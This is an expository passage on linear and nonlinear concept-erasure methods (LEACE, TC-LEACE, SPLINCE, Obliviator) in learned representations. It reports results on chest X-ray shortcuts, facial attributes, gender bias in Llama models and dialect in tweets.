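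TC-LEACE treats the labels as correct. That seems reasonable for collapsed lungs, which experts marked on the X-rays. If the labels were past hiring decisions, TC-LEACE would preserve any prejudice in them, as equalised odds does.

### Results on the X-rays

The main experiment used RAD-DINO, an image model that was trained on chest X-rays and turns each image into 768 numbers. He and colleagues fitted the erasers on one group of patients, trained the attackers (models that guess who has a tube) on a second, and tested on a third. The table gives AUROCs. "Best attacker" means either a linear model or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data.

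| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| – collapsed lung without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| – collapsed lung with a tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Diagnosis, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all patients, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, best attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
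| Tube, same diagnosis, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

The two indented rows compare collapsed lungs with X-rays that show neither a collapsed lung nor a tube.

The unedited linear classifier was probably using the tube as a shortcut. Its diagnosis score predicted which patients had tubes with an AUROC of 0.909, higher than the 0.886 that a perfect diagnosis would give. LEACE lowered this to 0.569, but it also made treated collapsed lungs much harder to detect than untreated ones. Nearly three-quarters of the lost accuracy came from pairs in which only one patient had a tube. The formula predicted a loss of 0.146 from those pairs, but the measured loss was 0.128 because erasure was imperfect on new patients.

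TC-LEACE avoided about three-quarters of LEACE's total loss, and the best attacker could detect tubes among X-rays with the same diagnosis almost equally well after either method. In two other image models, TC-LEACE reduced the loss similarly but leaked slightly more information about tubes than LEACE did.

Both erasers narrowed or reversed the classifier's advantage on treated patients, but neither improved its ranking of untreated ones. TC-LEACE lowered the AUROC for untreated collapsed lungs to 0.854, from 0.886 without any edit. Erasure may still help when a radiologist's worklist mixes treated and untreated patients, because it stops a tube from moving a patient up the list.

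The small neural network lost only 0.021 under LEACE, so most of the information about the diagnosis remained in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use. Much of the information about tubes remained too, but LEACE still passed two common checks. A linear model trained to find tubes in the data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5, as the method guarantees. The best attacker on new patients scored 0.804, below the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone, which could suggest that the vectors contained no information about tubes beyond what the diagnosis implies. Only the comparison within each diagnosis showed that they did. TC-LEACE would also look worse than LEACE if judged by the attack on all patients, because it deliberately keeps the association between tubes and diagnosis.

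TC-LEACE's guarantee didn't hold well for new patients. Only 170 images show a tube without a collapsed lung, and about 100 of them were available for fitting a direction in 768 dimensions. When He and colleagues tested the erasers on the same images used to fit them, a linear attacker scored 0.502 and 0.483 within the two diagnoses after TC-LEACE, which is no better than chance. After LEACE, it scored 0.564 and 0.530, and the proof predicts this remaining leakage. The neural network still reached 0.655 after TC-LEACE.

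They also tested an older method that subtracts the average difference between the groups from the representation of every patient with a tube, much like the subtraction from the perfect detector above. This edit was meant to hide the tube but made it easier to detect, raising the neural network's AUROC for tubes within a diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

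Data from one hospital's chest tubes give only one value of β, so He and colleagues repeated the test on 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. In each pair, they treated one attribute as the label and erased the other. The associations ranged from almost zero to 0.684, for smiling and high cheekbones.

With four image models, the best attackers could still detect the erased attribute after LEACE. Their average AUROC among faces with the same label was 0.860 to 0.900, and they kept more than 90% of their original advantage over chance.

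Linear classifiers lost more AUROC when the association was stronger, as the formula predicts. Pairs of faces that differed in the erased attribute accounted for an average loss of 0.011 to 0.014 over all 85 tests, and 0.031 to 0.039 in the third of tests with the strongest associations. The formula predicted this loss to within about 0.003 on average using only measurements from before the erasure, so a developer could estimate the loss in advance.

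TC-LEACE removed about two-thirds of the loss where the label and attribute were strongly associated. It did slightly worse than LEACE where the association was weak, probably because it removes two directions instead of one. Across all 85 pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Erasing within each label therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the association is strong and every combination of label and attribute has enough examples.

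### Protecting the label's signal

Another approach is to keep erasing the attribute overall but protect the information about the label. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, do this with SPLINCE, which an early version of the paper called SPLICE. If P is the matrix that edits the vectors x, z the attribute and y the label, SPLINCE requires

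P Cov(x, z) = 0 and P Cov(x, y) = Cov(x, y).

The covariance Cov(x, y) measures how each number in the vector varies with the label. The first condition is the same as LEACE's, and the second preserves the linear signal for the label. Both conditions can hold unless the label and attribute vary along the same direction.

The extra condition often makes no difference. Holstege and colleagues prove that SPLINCE and LEACE give exactly the same predictions if someone retrains an ordinary linear classifier on the edited vectors without a penalty on large weights. Both methods discard the same direction, and the classifier can adjust its weights to undo any other difference. He and colleagues confirmed this on the X-rays, where the two methods differed by at most 0.009 for retrained linear models.

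With a penalty on the weights, SPLINCE did better as the association between label and attribute grew. Holstege and colleagues erased gender from a classifier that recognises professors, and language from one that detects toxic comments. In both cases, SPLINCE had higher overall and worst-group accuracy than LEACE when the association was strong.

The choice of method also matters when the model is not retrained, as is usual with language models. Holstege and colleagues tested this with three Llama models on sentences about professions. Some words, such as "waitress", give factual information about gender, while others, such as "plumber", only suggest it through a stereotype. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" change when a word's stereotype score or factual score for "male" rises by one, so a value of 1 means no influence.

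| Model | Stereotype, unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE | Fact, unedited | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.20 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the stereotype's influence and slightly reversed it. SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE, but in the two Llama 2 models it raised that influence far above its original level, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve behaviour. Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE can distort the vectors and sometimes fails in a model's middle layers.

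The impossibility result still applies to SPLINCE. Because SPLINCE erases the attribute overall and keeps the linear signal for the label, conditional leakage must remain if the attribute and label are associated.

### Nonlinear erasure

Neural networks can recover what linear erasure leaves behind, so Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, look for a projection that makes the entire distributions of the two groups, not just their averages, as similar as possible. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

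They tested this on the same kind of biographies that Belrose and colleagues used. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time, and always guessing the most common occupation 33.5%.

| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy (%) | Occupation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| 150 | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| 50 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

Almost completely hiding gender from a neural network lowered occupation accuracy by about 26 percentage points. Keeping 250 dimensions was a compromise that reduced accuracy less, from 79.5% to 70.1%, and narrowed the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their occupation from 0.156 to 0.106.

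Erasing dialect from tweets reduced accuracy on the main task much less than erasing gender from biographies did. Saillenfest and Lemberger lowered a neural network's accuracy at detecting African American English from 88.0% to 57.2%, while its accuracy on sentiment fell only from 75.8% to 70.2%. The two rival methods did even better. Dialect and sentiment were balanced in the tweets, so β was zero, whereas gender and occupation are associated in the biographies. The smaller loss fits the theory, although telling happy tweets from sad ones is also easier than choosing among 28 occupations.

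In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2025) instead erase the attribute gradually. At each step, they train a network to reduce any statistical dependence on the attribute, then rearrange the result to make the useful information easier to preserve. Erasure lost more useful information when the data linked dialect and sentiment more strongly, and less when the representations came from more capable language models. When they used representations from the language model DeepSeek and had access to the occupation labels, the method hid gender from the neural networks they tried, with only a mild loss of accuracy in predicting occupations.

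Akbari and colleagues suggest that the drop in performance after erasure reflects what a particular model has learned, not necessarily a real link between gender and occupation. That can only be part of the explanation, because the impossibility result also covers nonlinear erasure. If a representation is independent of the tube but still informative about the lung, some conditional leakage must remain. Such a representation also can't support a perfect diagnosis, because a perfect diagnosis would be correlated with the tube.

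The unavoidable loss may be hard to see in overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier's decisions are independent of tubes and it is right about every patient without one. It then flags 11% of those patients, so it must also flag 11% of patients with tubes, 88% of whom have a collapsed lung. It will be wrong about at least 77% of patients with tubes, but they are so few that it can still be right about 94% of all images.

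As with adversarial debiasing, a stronger attacker might still recover the attribute. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that protecting against every nonlinear attacker without ruining the data is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

### Is zero information the right goal?

Perhaps an edit shouldn't have to remove all information about a concept. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue this in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, using a hypothetical language model that produces only two verb forms, "goes" 70% of the time and "walk" 30%. One direction in its representation encodes whether the verb is singular or plural, and another encodes which verb it is.

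Erasing the singular–plural direction is clearly the right edit, but the verb still reveals the number, because "goes" is always singular and "walk" is always plural. By the usual measure, the edit removes none of the 0.88 bits of information about number. Removing all of it would require erasing the verb as well.

Guerner and colleagues therefore measure what would remain if the two directions were independent. They pair every value along one direction with every value along the other, including pairs the model never produces, such as a singular "walk". In this artificial data, the verb no longer predicts the number, so erasing the singular–plural direction counts as a complete success.

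On X-rays, the equivalent would be to remove the tube's appearance and keep the lung's, even though a collapsed lung makes a tube more likely. This is a sensible goal when the concept is a shortcut, because the classifier is supposed to examine the lung. It is riskier when the concept is a protected attribute such as gender, because removing only gender's own direction would leave proxies such as a career break untouched. Whoever makes the edit has to decide whether the correlated information is a legitimate reason for the prediction, which can't be determined from the correlation alone.
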